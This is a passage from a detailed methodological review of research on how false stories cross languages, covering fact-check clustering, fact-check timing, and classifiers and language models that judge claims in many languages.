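Expert coders also checked the groups in four rounds. In each round, they took 100 random groups and judged whether the two least similar fact-checks in each group were about the same claim. The first three rounds led the researchers to clean the data further, for example by removing publishers' names. In the last round, the coders found that 7 of the 100 pairs were about different claims. With a sample of that size, the true error rate is probably between 3 and 14 percent.

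That is fairly good, but most groups of this size are probably pairs, in which chaining can't cause an error. Larger groups are more likely to contain a wrong link, and their stories also seem to have spread furthest. A researcher who selects the most widespread stories will therefore get a disproportionate number of wrongly linked groups.

The check also couldn't find matches the program missed, and these may be common across languages. In the 2023 tests by Pikuliak and colleagues, LaBSE was far worse at matching posts to fact-checks across languages than within one. Matching a post to a claim is harder than matching two claims, but a similar weakness here would mean the 32.26 percent figure is too low.

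The researchers also checked whether fact-checks in a group gave the same verdict. At thresholds above 0.825, more than 90 percent of them did. This is weak evidence, as the researchers acknowledge, because fact-checkers rate most of the claims they examine as false or mostly false.

### Comparing the groups with chance

Whether 32.26 percent is a lot depends on what the figure would be if language made no difference to which claims matched. Many groups would still be in a single language because some languages are so common in the data. To estimate how many, Quelle and colleagues kept every link in place and gave each fact-check a random language, drawn from the overall distribution. They then compared the number of groups in one, two, three and four or more languages with the real numbers.

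For a group of two, the chance of getting two different languages is:

chance of a mixed pair = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_N²)

Here p₁ to p_N are the languages' shares of the fact-checks. If half were in English, 30 percent in Spanish and 20 percent in Hindi, the chance would be 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or 62 percent. In the real data, groups stayed within one language significantly more often than in the random version.

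This rules out the idea that language has no effect, which few people would have believed, but it doesn't show that language itself was the barrier. A story about a Brazilian school interests mostly Brazilians, who mostly read Portuguese. The preprint's word counts are consistent with local interest explaining the pattern. "Pfizer" was 2.86 times as frequent in groups with several languages as in groups with one, while "Brazil" was only a quarter as frequent. LaBSE could also have produced some of the pattern by missing matches across languages. A stricter comparison would shuffle languages only among claims on the same topic.

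The published study also found that stories were more likely to spread within a language family. According to the preprint, 80.7 percent of the claims that crossed languages did so within one family. The preprint took its classification from Ethnologue, a catalogue of languages that puts English, Spanish, Hindi and Russian in the Indo-European family. If the researchers used families that broad, we can infer little from the figure about whether readers could understand the other language.

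### Do claims change more when they cross languages?

Quelle and colleagues report that claims drift over time and change more when they cross languages. To measure this, the preprint took the two least similar fact-checks in each group and found the shortest chain of links between them. It then estimated how their similarity depended on the length of that chain and the number of languages, using 8,362 groups:

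similarity = 1.0354 − 0.002 × languages − 0.0625 × length

A story in four languages would thus have a similarity only 0.006 lower than a story in one language with a chain of the same length. Each extra step in the chain lowers similarity by 0.0625, about 31 times as much as each extra language. Counting the switches between languages along the chain, rather than the number of languages, gives an even smaller effect of 0.0014. Both effects are statistically significant, but even a tiny effect can be significant with thousands of groups.

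The effect of chain length is partly built into the method. Two fact-checks that score above 0.875 normally have a direct link, so a pair connected only by a longer chain almost certainly scores below 0.875. The strong result for length therefore isn't good evidence that stories change as they travel. But stories in several languages may have longer chains because translators and fact-checkers alter them. Holding length constant would hide that part of the change, so the full effect of language could be larger than 0.002.

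The embedding model could easily produce a difference this small. A sentence and its perfect translation rarely get a similarity of exactly 1, so adding a language can lower the score even when the claim is the same. The preprint reports similar results with three other multilingual models, which makes a peculiarity of LaBSE a less likely explanation, but all four models could share the same weakness. Researchers could test this by embedding professional translations of the same claims and measuring how far the similarity drops.

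Fact-checkers' wording is another possible cause, since their summaries differ even when they check the same footage, as with the Madrid video. The preprint also used a fact-check's headline or description when the claim field was empty, so some of its "claims" may be partly corrections. It acknowledges that fact-checkers have some editorial freedom in phrasing claims, and recommends studying the original posts.

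The method may also err in the other direction, understating how much stories change between languages. If a story changes so much that no version scores above 0.875 with any other, the program leaves it out of the group, so the method can't measure the largest changes.

The finding about time has a similar problem. In the preprint, the average similarity between fact-checks that were in the same group but not directly linked fell from 0.80 to 0.73 over a year. People may have altered the stories, or the program may have grouped similar stories about different events together.

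A small case study suggests that a claim doesn't always become less accurate when it moves into another language. *Risk Communication and Infodemic Misframing in Legionella spp. Environmental Surveillance* (2026) followed a figure of 50 percent from tests for *Legionella* bacteria in hotels. Many reports repeated the figure without explaining that the tests had targeted hotels linked to cases of disease. The story began in Greece, where 36 of 43 items (84 percent) contained this distortion or a worse one, compared with 5 of 12 German items and 4 of 22 British ones. Perhaps the foreign outlets had a better source, or more time to read it. A researcher who assumed that the Greek version was the accurate one would have been wrong, though these are small numbers from a single story.

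The evidence that claims change more between languages is weak. Claims clearly do change in some cases, as when Japanese posts added a discount to the Madrid story. But the preprint's regression finds an effect so small that the measuring method might explain all of it.

### MultiClaimNet: asking language models to judge the links

A newer approach uses language models to check whether two claims match, instead of relying on a similarity threshold alone. In *MultiClaimNet*, Panchendrarajan, Míguez and Zubiaga (2025) used this approach to group about 204,000 fact-checked claims from MultiClaim. They embedded English translations of the claims and paired each claim with its nearest neighbour. They then used GPT-4, Phi-3 14B and Falcon 40B to classify whether the claims in each pair were the same, and linked a pair only if all three models classified it as a match.

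This gave about 54,000 links. A second round of checks for separate groups about the same story reduced the number of groups only from 31,200 to 30,900. Agreement between any two of the three models was 77 to 80 percent in the first round but as low as 41 percent in the second, so deciding whether two groups belong together seems harder than judging close neighbours.

The final groups contain 85,300 claims in 78 languages. About 42 percent of the original claims had a match, four times the share that Quelle and colleagues found. Nearly half the groups covered more than one language. The grouping method accounts for only part of the difference between the two studies, because their collections differ and Quelle and colleagues removed near-identical fact-checks by the same publisher. Still, anyone who quotes a single figure for how often false stories cross languages should say how the researchers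 grouped them.

Panchendrarajan and colleagues still chain their links, so a text that makes two claims, like B in the invented example, can join different stories. Their largest group has 54 claims about Russian attacks in Ukraine, and they warn that these may refer to different events. Similar descriptions may refer to different pictures or videos, so a program would need to compare the images as well. *MultiCaption* (2026), a dataset for that kind of work, contains about 11,000 pairs of claims about visual content. Of these, 2,957 pair claims in two different languages, though a third of those are in Hindi and English.

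The *MultiClaimNet* team also made two smaller collections from pairs that fact-checkers and researchers had already labelled. ClaimMatch has 1,171 claims in 192 groups, and people labelled all of its pairs. ClaimCheck is about the same size, with a mixture of human and automatic labels. Tests of standard grouping programs on the three collections produced errors such as these:

| One claim | The other claim | What the program did |
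|---|---|---|
| "Tedros Adhanom was arrested by Interpol" | "WHO Chief Arrested For Crimes Against Humanity" | Separated them |
| "Picture shows Zelenskyy's Russian passport" | Zelensky has a Russian passport, not a Ukrainian one | Separated them |
| The American Rescue Plan helped create nearly 10 million jobs | Joe Biden says that it did | Separated them |
| "Maduro has threatened to send missiles to Spain" | Maduro wants Brazil's military to overthrow Bolsonaro | Merged them |

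Whether the third row is an error depends on the purpose. The two claims belong together on a map of where a story spread. But if Biden did say it, the version that quotes him is true even if the plan created far fewer jobs than he said, so a researcher who copied one verdict to the whole group could mislabel one of the claims.

### Claim2Vec

In 2026, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga used these data to train Claim2Vec, the embedding model for matching claims. They trained it on claims about politics and tested it mainly on claims about Covid-19, to see whether it would work on an unfamiliar topic. The grouping program started with each claim on its own and repeatedly merged the two closest groups until the remaining ones were too far apart. Because this method compares whole groups, a single claim that falls between two stories is less likely to join them than in simple chaining.

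They scored the results with the adjusted Rand index, or ARI:

ARI = (R − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

R is the share of all pairs of claims that the program correctly puts together or keeps apart, judged against the reference groups. R₀ is the share expected by chance. Most pairs are unrelated, so R₀ is very high. If R is 0.99 and R₀ is 0.98, the ARI is only 0.5.

| Embedding model | ClaimCheck | ClaimMatch | MultiClaim, Covid-19 half |
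|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 0.751 | 0.456 | 0.511 |
| BGE-M3, before the extra training | 0.845 | 0.644 | 0.610 |
| Claim2Vec | 0.906 | 0.762 | 0.626 |

Claim2Vec beat or essentially equalled all 14 other models on each collection. Its clear lead over LaBSE suggests that repeating the study by Quelle and colleagues with a newer model could noticeably change the results. Claim2Vec's gains over BGE-M3 were also larger for groups spanning several languages than for groups in one, which makes such a change more likely.

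On the largest collection, though, the gain over BGE-M3 was small. Language models labelled both the training and test pairs in that collection, so a good score partly reflects agreement with those models. The ClaimMatch result is better evidence because people labelled the pairs, although both collections came from Google's database of fact-checks and may share some claims.

The extra training did much more to group versions of the same story than to keep different stories apart. On the Covid-19 claims, it cut wrong splits by 25 percent, from 8,474 to 6,383, but wrong merges by only 7 percent, from 3,495 to 3,258. A wrong split makes a story seem to have reached fewer languages than it did, and a wrong merge can make it seem to have reached more.

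The errors also varied by language. Arabic, English, French, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish had fairly low error rates, while Macedonian, Bulgarian, Czech and Persian had persistently high ones. In Korean, Russian and Thai the errors were mainly wrong merges, and in Azerbaijani mainly wrong splits. If a researcher used Claim2Vec to compare how false stories spread in Thai and Azerbaijani, these errors alone could make Thai appear better connected to the rest of the world.

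### Why the order of fact-checks isn't the order of spread

Once a program has grouped the fact-checks, it is tempting to sort them by date and draw arrows from the earliest language to the next. But the date of a fact-check depends on when the story arrived and on how long somebody took to check it:

gap between fact-checks = gap between arrivals + difference in checking time

Suppose a story reaches Hindi speakers on day 2 and English speakers on day 5. The Hindi fact-check takes ten days and appears on day 12, while the English one takes one day and appears on day 6. The map would show the story moving from English to Hindi, even though it reached Hindi speakers first. The published study by Quelle and colleagues found that fact-checkers took longer over claims that had crossed languages, so differences in checking time are likely to matter for the stories on the map.

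Full Fact was the last to publish on the Madrid video, but it had found the earliest copy. The first Spanish and English fact-checks appeared on the same day, so their dates can't show which language the story appeared in first.

Short gaps are especially hard to interpret because a delay of a few days at one organisation is often enough to reverse the order. In the largest *MultiClaimNet* collection, half of the repeats came within 1.6 days of the first claim in the group, and three quarters within 29.3 days. In the preprint by Quelle and colleagues, 56 percent of linked fact-checks were no more than a week apart.

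When a story is fact-checked in one language months later than in another, it may have arrived late, or it may have circulated for months before anyone checked it. Singh, Scarton and colleagues note in *Breaking Language Barriers with MMTweets* that similar false claims persist in several languages even when a fact-check has existed in another language for months.

### Tracing the original posts

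Original posts give much better evidence of the order in which a story reaches different languages. In *A cross-lingual analysis on the spread of misinformation*, Lai, Toriumi and Yoshida (2023) compared when Japanese and English users retweeted false claims that the drug ivermectin was an effective treatment for Covid-19. Japanese users often found and widely shared English tweets before English users did, although the researchers had expected popular English tweets to reach Japanese users later.

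So the language of a post may differ from that of its audience. Counting these tweets by language would show the story growing in English, even though Japanese users did much of the early sharing. The finding covers only one topic and two languages on Twitter, but it is a good reason not to assume that stories start in English and then spread to other languages.

*A multilingual analysis of pro Russian misinformation on Twitter*, a 2024 study of false claims about the invasion of Ukraine, also found surprising interest in the claims in Japanese-language tweets and, to a lesser extent, in Korean ones. It didn't investigate who posted the tweets or why, so the spread could reflect a campaign, ordinary users or both.

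Much sharing happens in private messages, which researchers can't normally collect. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (2025) used messages sent to tiplines, WhatsApp numbers run by fact-checking organisations. Among 580 claims in three languages, some came from several users, and similar claims appeared in different languages. The number of messages rose and fell with the election and with Covid-19 cases. Tipline messages reflect the actual spread more closely than a list of fact-checks does, but they come only from people who know about the tipline and decide to write to it, and the study included only claims that had been fact-checked.

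The researchers used Google Translate to compare messages across languages. It made some mistakes and failed on some very long messages. They corrected these errors by hand, which would be impractical for a collection as large as the one Quelle and colleagues used.

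## Judging whether a story is false in another language

Searching for an existing fact-check doesn't help if nobody has checked the story. A researcher with thousands of unchecked Romanian posts may want a program to estimate which are false. The program can use a classifier trained on other languages, a search for reports of the same event abroad, or a large language model that gives a verdict directly. A classifier usually relies only on the text, while a search adds outside reports. A language model uses what it learned in training, plus any evidence the researcher supplies.

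### CrossFake: learning from English, judging Chinese

In 2020, researchers had thousands of labelled English news articles about Covid-19 but very few in Chinese. Du, Dou and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-lingual COVID-19 Fake News Detection*, describe CrossFake, a classifier that learned only from the English articles. It worked as follows:

1. They collected 2,840 English articles, about half of them fake, from three existing datasets.
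2. They split each article into pieces of 500 tokens (words or parts of words), because the text model they used, BERT, can read only 512 at a time.
3. They embedded each piece, averaged the embeddings for the article, and trained a classifier to label the result real or fake.
4. They translated each Chinese test article into English with Google Translate and split it into pieces of 100 tokens.
5. The classifier judged each piece, and an article counted as fake if the average of these judgements was at least 0.8.

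In a second version, the classifier classified each article once, using the average embedding of the whole translated text. The test used 200 Chinese articles, 86 fake and 114 real. The F1 scores in this table are for the fake articles.

| Method | Chinese text | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossFake, judging each piece | Translated | 75.0 | 70.7 |
| CrossFake, judging the average | Translated | 73.6 | 73.5 |
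| SAFE, an older English classifier | Translated | 71.6 | 71.0 |
| EMET, a multilingual classifier | Original | 45.9 | 51.9 |
| CLEF, a multilingual classifier | Original | 43.1 | 59.5 |
| Calling every article fake | None needed | 43.0 | 60.1 |

The two classifiers applied to the original Chinese could not usefully distinguish fake articles from real ones. CLEF found 97 percent of the fake articles because it labeled nearly everything fake. Du and colleagues suggest that the models behind these classifiers predated the pandemic and had not been trained on its vocabulary. Google Translate also handled the new vocabulary poorly, rendering the Chinese term for the coronavirus as "new crown virus". Translating the English training articles into Chinese also worked badly.

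Translating first was clearly the better choice in 2021. Multilingual models have since improved a great deal, as the near-tie in the 2025 claim retrieval competition suggests, so this comparison is a poor guide to current models.

CrossFake's lead over SAFE is small, at about seven articles out of 200, and the accuracy of the better version had a standard deviation of 3.9 points between training runs. Du and colleagues also wanted to catch false claims that appear late in a long article, such as the claim that coconut oil destroys the coronavirus, but the rule in step 5 makes this harder. If only one piece in five looks fake, the average will normally be well below 0.8 and the article will pass.

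The way annotators found the Chinese articles is a bigger problem. They took English articles from two of the three training datasets, translated the titles, and searched Chinese news sites for articles making the same claims. CrossFake was therefore probably trained on English versions of most test stories, with the correct labels. Its 75 percent may largely measure how well it matches stories to ones in its training data. Claim retrieval also matches stories to known ones, and it gives the researcher a fact-check to read.

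### Adversarial transfer

Another early method, adversarial transfer, needs no translation. Developers train two networks together. One predicts whether a text is false, and the other tries to guess the text's language from the first network's embedding. The first network learns to reduce this quantity:

loss = verdict loss − λ × language loss

The verdict loss is high when the first network misjudges the text, and the language loss is high when the second network can't tell the language. The total is the verdict loss minus the language loss multiplied by a constant, λ, which sets how much the language loss matters. If λ is 0.1 and the verdict loss is 0.30, a language loss of 0.70 gives a total of 0.23, while a language loss of 0.10 gives 0.29. Training seeks a lower total, so it favours embeddings that hide the language.

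If an embedding doesn't reveal which language a post is in, a rule learned from English should apply equally well to Hindi. But the rule may be bad. If most false posts in the English data are about vaccines, the network may learn to label any post about vaccines as false, and it will then make the same mistake in Hindi. Hiding the language can also remove useful information, since the topics people write about differ between languages.

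### PolyTruth: training on many languages at once

With enough labelled data, developers can train a model on many languages together. For *PolyTruth*, Gouliev, Wang and Waters (2025) started with 30,243 false statements that European fact-checkers had debunked between 2009 and 2024. They paired each with a true statement on the same subject, usually generated by an OpenAI model. The collection covers at least 25 languages. They trained five multilingual models on 80 percent of the statements and tested them on 10 percent.

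| Model | Accuracy, all languages (%) | F1, languages with many examples | F1, languages with few examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 79.3 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| XLM | 81.0 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| mT5 | 84.6 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| XLM-R | 85.4 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| RemBERT | 87.1 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

The better models' F1 scores fell less in languages with few examples. RemBERT's fell by 13 points and mBERT's by 22. These averages are approximate, because languages such as Greek and Slovak had only a few hundred training examples, and so only a few dozen test statements each. The grouping is also inconsistent, since Gouliev and colleagues count Hungarian as a language with many examples in one place and with few in another.

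*PolyTruth* doesn't test performance on languages missing from the training data or compare multilingual training with translation. Gouliev and colleagues cite work by Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, who found in 2024 that training on several languages together can improve results for languages with little data but somewhat worsen them for languages with plenty. A researcher who has labelled posts in the target language should therefore probably include them in the training data.

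### Does the classifier detect falsehood?

A classifier that sees only a statement can't look up whether it is true. For example, the statement that Romania's government plans to tax online bank transfers contains no evidence about the government's plans. An accuracy of 87 percent is therefore surprisingly high, and the most likely explanation is that the true and false statements in *PolyTruth* are written differently.

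Gouliev and colleagues print six pairs as examples. These are three of them, in English translation:

| Original language | False statement | True statement |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Spain will ban gas ovens in homes from 2025 | The government is only studying aid for efficient appliances, and no such ban exists |
| Romanian | The government will introduce a 5% tax on every online bank transaction in 2025 | The finance ministry denies it, and there is no such bill |
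| Latvian | Latvia will abolish the euro and introduce a digital currency in 2025 | The finance ministry explains that there are no such plans |

The true statements are corrections, and five of the six contain a word such as "no", "not" or "never", while none of the false ones do. A program that called a statement true whenever it contained such a word would get 11 of the 12 right, or 92 percent, without using any information about Spain, Romania or Latvia. Six pairs are far too few to estimate the rule's accuracy on the whole collection, but they show that a classifier could score highly by learning the style of a denial. Such a classifier would label a false claim such as "vaccines do not prevent measles" as true.

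The classifier may also learn to recognise sources. ReCOVery, one of the datasets used to train CrossFake, labels articles by the reliability of the website that published them. A classifier trained on it can do well by learning the writing style of unreliable websites, but it will then misjudge a true article on such a site or a false one in a respected newspaper. This matters even more across languages, because the style of American conspiracy sites may be of little use for spotting a false story in Thai.

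Gouliev and colleagues found some errors that fit this explanation. The classifiers had difficulty with false population figures, which can't be recognized as false without outside knowledge, and with Romanian medical claims that sounded plausible. Some also classified a Spanish satirical claim as true.

A better test would use true statements from the same kinds of posts as the false ones, and would keep every version of a test story out of the training data. Gouliev and colleagues kept statements from the same fact-check together, but two organisations may have checked the same story in different languages. The grouping methods from the previous section could find most of these repeats.

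### Multiverse: looking for the story in other languages

Searching for other reports at least gives the program some outside evidence. Dementieva, Kuimov and Panchenko (2022), in *Multiverse*, start from the idea that true news spreads widely across languages and that false news gets less coverage abroad. Their method has five steps:

1. Translate an English headline into French, German, Spanish and Russian.
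2. Search Google for the headline in all five languages and keep the first ten results for each.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between the original article and each result. If the result contains a word such as "fake", "false" or "lie" in its own language, set the similarity to 0.
4. Look up how popular each result's website is.
5. Give the 50 similarities and 50 popularity ranks to a classifier, alone or with features of the article's writing, such as word choice, punctuation and readability.

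The word check in step 3 is meant to catch debunking articles, but it would also remove support from a true report about a politician caught in a lie. Dementieva and colleagues also tried a model that judges whether one text follows from another. It matched human judgements 70 percent of the time on whether a search result supported the original story, while cosine similarity matched them 82 percent of the time. They chose the cut-off for cosine similarity using the same 1,000 pairs, so the 82 percent is probably a little high.

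They then tested the classifier on three English datasets. FakeNewsAMT covers general news, Celebrity covers gossip about famous people, and ReCOVery covers Covid-19. These are the F1 scores:

| Information used | FakeNewsAMT | Celebrity | ReCOVery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing features only | 0.739 | 0.750 | 0.870 |
| English search results only | 0.592 | 0.550 | 0.793 |
| Search results in five languages only | 0.864 | 0.619 | 0.829 |
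| Writing features and English results | 0.801 | 0.759 | 0.804 |
| Writing features and results in five languages | 0.937 | 0.800 | 0.916 |

Adding search results in five languages to the writing features raised the score by 20 points on FakeNewsAMT and by about 5 points on each of the others. Dementieva and colleagues report that these improvements were statistically significant. They also report much larger gains for some BERT-based classifiers, including a rise from 0.800 to 0.982 on Celebrity. But two of the other BERT scores can't be right, because F1 is an average of precision and recall and is higher than both, so I would put little weight on any of the BERT results.

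The large gain on FakeNewsAMT is less impressive than it looks. Workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk (the "AMT" in the name), a website for small online tasks, wrote the fake articles for the dataset. No newspaper in any language had reported those stories, so a search for them would find little support. False stories that circulate online usually appear on other websites too.

Using five languages also gave the classifier up to 50 results instead of 10, so some of the advantage over English alone could come from having more results. A fairer comparison would have used 50 English results.

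In a separate test, six people judged 20 stories after reading the search results. Each story had three judges, and 57 of the 60 judgements (95 percent) were right. This is weak evidence that the foreign results helped, because no group judged the stories without them. The judges could also see which website had published each story, and one of the fake stories, about a mosquito whose bite causes pregnancy, was plainly implausible.

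### True stories that nobody abroad reports

A lack of foreign coverage is good evidence against a story only if foreign media would have covered it had it been true. Bayes' rule shows how much difference this makes:

odds that the story is false = earlier odds × P(no foreign reports | false) / P(no foreign reports | true)

Suppose a story claims that Israel has invented a coronavirus vaccine, and that before searching, there are even odds that it is false. If the story were true, there might be only a 5 percent chance of finding no foreign reports of it, compared with 80 percent if it were false. Finding none would then make the odds 0.80/0.05, or 16 to 1, that the story is false.

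Suppose the story is that a school near Sylhet, in Bangladesh, has closed because of flooding. Foreign media would almost certainly ignore it whether or not it was true, so the probability of finding no foreign coverage might be 99 percent if the story is false and 95 percent if it is true. The ratio is 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, so the lack of coverage is almost no evidence that the story is false. But a classifier trained on world news has learned to treat missing coverage as a strong sign of falsehood, and may label the story false.

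Dementieva and colleagues recognise this problem and limit their method to news of worldwide importance. They suggest using Wikipedia to measure how well known the people and places in a story are, and searching in the languages of neighbouring countries. The first suggestion depends on entity linking, which works worst for obscure names, and many local stories contain such names. They also tested the method only on articles written in English. A true story in Telugu or Irish is less likely to have foreign coverage than one in English, so the method would probably label more true stories as false in those languages.

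The opposite error is to judge a false story true because it has spread to other languages. In the *Multiverse* test, the search found French and Russian copies of a fake story about a lottery winner who dumped manure on his former boss's lawn. The popularity ranks are supposed to help here, since the copies were on obscure websites. They would help less with the Madrid video, which RT shared. An operation such as the Pravda network can also produce apparent agreement in dozens of languages by copying its own articles.

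The search for the lottery story also found an American fact-check and a Spanish list of the year's most successful fake stories. So the method works for an old story partly by finding existing fact-checks, which a new story won't have.

### Asking a language model from memory

Large language models can give a verdict on a claim in almost any language without special training. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 61,514 fact-checked claims in 30 languages. The models had to answer "true", "false" or "no verdict" without being given any evidence. In this table, the last column is calculated from the other two.

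| Model | No verdict (%) | Correct when it gave a verdict (%) | Correct out of all claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.0 | 73.3 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.6 | 69.4 | 57.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.4 | 63.8 | 57.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.6 | 54.6 | 40.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 36.7 | 53.4 | 33.8 |

GPT-4o was the most accurate when it answered, but it gave no verdict on more than 40% of the claims. That may be best for a fact-checker, who can look into those claims by hand, but it is a problem for a researcher counting false stories, because the claims without a verdict may differ from the rest.

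GPT-3.5's error rate varied greatly by language:

- Serbian: 49.9 percent
- Arabic: 46.0 percent
- Polish: 41.9 percent
- German: 17.1 percent
- Dutch: 12.5 percent

The amount of data in each language doesn't explain this order well. Wang and colleagues classify Arabic as high-resource and Dutch as low-resource, yet GPT-3.5 made almost four times as many errors in Arabic as in Dutch.

Part of the explanation is that each language had different claims. One Serbian claim was that agricultural exports in the first months of 2011 were 40 percent higher than a year before. Fact-checkers rated it true, but GPT-3.5 called it false. One German claim was that the coronavirus contains parts of HIV and so must come from a laboratory, and all five models correctly called it false. Checking the Serbian claim requires old trade figures, while the German claim is a famous rumour that many websites had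 debunked. Comparing these two results therefore shows very little about how well GPT-3.5 reads Serbian.

Saju and colleagues tried to separate these influences with a regression that also included the claim's age and whether it was worded as a fact or an opinion. The odds of a correct answer in Arabic were still 0.43 times those in English. If GPT-3.5 were right on 75 percent of English claims, it would be right on about 56 percent of otherwise similar Arabic ones. This is better evidence of a real language difference than the raw error rates, but the regression couldn't account for everything that makes a claim hard to judge, such as how few websites discuss it.

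The models did worse on claims worded as facts than on those worded as opinions. GPT-4o was right on 64.8 percent of the factual claims and 78.8 percent of the opinions. GPT-3.5 had sorted the claims, and a manual review of 50 agreed with it on 48. However, it classed the HIV rumour as an opinion even though the rumour can be checked, and the "opinions" evidently include some bold and easily recognised falsehoods.

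GPT-3.5 was also more accurate on claims from after its official training cutoff (79.8 percent) than on earlier ones (66.1 percent). If that date is right, it can't have remembered the later events. Saju and colleagues suggest that models partly judge by style and plausibility, a weakness *PolyTruth* may share. Fact-checkers may also have been checking more obvious hoaxes by then, or OpenAI may have updated the model after the cutoff.

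### Shah's test: evidence in four languages

A fairer way to use a language model is to give it evidence. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) paired 190 claims in each of four languages with their fact-checks. GPT-4o-mini removed the sentences that revealed the verdict. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, then read the remaining text and labelled each claim "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". Shah also tested the Greek and Romanian claims after machine translation into English.

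| Claims | Refuted by fact-checkers | Llama accuracy (%) | Qwen accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 181 of 190 | 80.00 | 58.42 |
| German | 109 of 190 | 70.53 | 63.68 |
| Greek | 161 of 190 | 24.74 | 46.84 |
| Greek, translated into English | 161 of 190 | 64.21 | 51.05 |
| Romanian | 171 of 190 | 17.89 | 34.21 |
| Romanian, translated into English | 171 of 190 | 50.53 | 42.63 |

Translation helped Llama much more than Qwen, closing just over half of Llama's gap between Romanian and English and about a third of Qwen's. Shah concludes that translation is a useful stopgap and attributes the remaining gap partly to context that translation loses.

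The word "accuracy" is misleading here. None of the claims was labelled "supported", and Shah says that the scores cover only refuted claims and count only the answer "refuted" as correct. The test therefore measures how often a model outputs "refuted", and a model that rejected every claim, true or false, would score 100 percent.

The figures don't quite fit that scoring rule either. Llama's 70.53 percent in German is 134 claims out of 190, but fact-checkers had refuted only 109 of the German claims. The scores may be the share of all 190 claims that the model labelled "refuted". In that case, at least 25 of Llama's German answers that were counted as correct were wrong.

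Llama's "refuted" verdicts did depend on the evidence. When Shah altered important details in 70 percent of the most relevant sentences, Llama's English score fell from 80.00 to 16.84 percent. Shah treats the drop as a failure, and it does show how easily false evidence could mislead the model. But a model that relies on the evidence should stop labeling a claim "refuted" if the altered evidence no longer contradicts it.

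### Is the remaining gap due to translation?

The comparison between original and translated Romanian is fairly sound because the claims were the same. Llama answered "refuted" 34 times with the originals and 96 times with the translations. This difference is far too large to be chance, so the language of the text affected the answers.

It is less clear that Llama reasoned better after translation. DeepSeek R1, another language model, rated the logic of Llama's explanations from 1 to 5. The average for Romanian rose only from 2.5 to 2.6, although the number of "refuted" answers nearly tripled. For Greek it rose from 2.9 to 3.2, and for English it was 3.6. GPT-4.1's ratings for Romanian also hardly changed. Some of the extra "refuted" answers may therefore have come from Llama being more likely to reject any claim in English. Including true claims in the test would show whether this happened,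 since Llama would then reject more of those too.

The comparison between translated Romanian and English is even weaker, because the claims were different. Fact-checkers refuted different numbers of claims across the languages, so Shah can't have used the same 190 claims in every language. The Romanian claims may have been harder, or their fact-checks may have contained less useful evidence. GPT-4o-mini may also have left more hints about the verdict in the English articles than in the others.

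It is also unclear whether Shah translated the evidence as well as the claims. If the evidence stayed in Romanian, Llama still had to read a Romanian article, and the remaining 29 points could come from that instead of from translation errors. A good test would have professional translators translate the same claims and evidence into each language, then compare their versions with machine translations to measure how much machine translation loses.

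Both models date from 2024 and are small enough to run on a home computer. Qwen got almost twice Llama's score on the original Greek, so the choice of model matters. Current models are far better in general and would probably show a smaller gap than the 62 points between Llama's English and Romanian scores.

### AfrIFact: the same claims in eleven languages

*AfrIFact* comes much closer to that test. Its annotators wrote health claims in English based on World Health Organization documents, and native speakers translated them into ten African languages, so a difference in scores can't come from one language having harder claims. Each language has about 700 test claims. The dataset also includes true claims. A program has to choose between "supports", "refutes" and "not enough information", so guessing scores about 33 percent.

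Most of the open models scored about 33 percent on average in the African languages when they had only instructions, a document and a claim. Gemma 3 27B, a larger model, scored close to 60 percent. The researchers also trained AfriqueQwen-14B, a model adapted to African languages, on about 2,300 examples from this and a second set of claims about culture and news. These are some of its health scores:

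| Language | Before training (%) | After training (%) | After training, with key sentences supplied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 33.4 | 49.9 | 65.2 |
| Swahili | 33.3 | 49.4 | 65.6 |
| Hausa | 33.3 | 48.9 | 64.2 |
| Yoruba | 33.5 | 48.5 | 62.4 |
| Igbo | 33.8 | 48.2 | 61.5 |
| Wolof | 33.3 | 39.7 | 46.9 |
| Twi | 33.3 | 39.8 | 45.2 |

When given the key sentences, the trained model scored within four points of its English score in eight of the ten African languages, but 18 points lower in Wolof and 20 points lower in Twi. With 700 claims per language, these gaps are too large to be due to chance. The model may have been trained on less Wolof and Twi text, or the human translations in those languages may have been weaker.

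Without the key sentences, the trained model scored 58.8 percent in English, 57.8 percent in Hausa and 39.3 percent in Twi on the claims about culture and news. Annotators wrote these claims separately in each language from local articles, so the comparison has the same weakness as Shah's. Supplying the key sentences raised the average across the African languages only from 49.2 to 49.7 percent.

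Before training, AfriqueQwen-14B scored 33 percent in Twi, but it did no better than guessing in English either, so the low score was not evidence of a problem with Twi. Adding three worked examples to the instructions raised its accuracy from 34 to 77 percent in the best case, higher than any of its scores after training. The model had probably misunderstood the task or the answer format. A researcher who sees a very low score in one language should therefore try a few worked examples before attributing the score to the language.

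## Comparing how countries' news media cover the same event

Multiverse counted similar foreign reports as support for a story. But media in two countries can report the same event and disagree about what happened, and a high similarity score won't show that disagreement. Anyone comparing coverage therefore needs to know what kind of similarity the program measures.

### The Kerch Strait incident

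On 25 November 2018, Russian forces seized three Ukrainian vessels near the Kerch Strait, which separates Crimea from the Russian mainland. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract factual statements about the incident from both countries' state media. In English, Russian outlets wrote that the Ukrainian ships had illegally crossed Russia's maritime border and that Russia had detained more than 20 sailors. Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russian border ships had fired on the vessels as they sailed from Odesa to Mariupol and captured 24 sailors.

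| Level | Question | Answer for these statements |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Do they describe the same happening? | Yes |
| Facts | Do they assert the same things? | Partly: both have the seizure, but only one side has the illegal crossing and only the other has the shooting |
| Framing | What kind of story do they tell? | Border enforcement in one, a military attack in the other |
| Stance | Whose side do they take? | Opposite sides |

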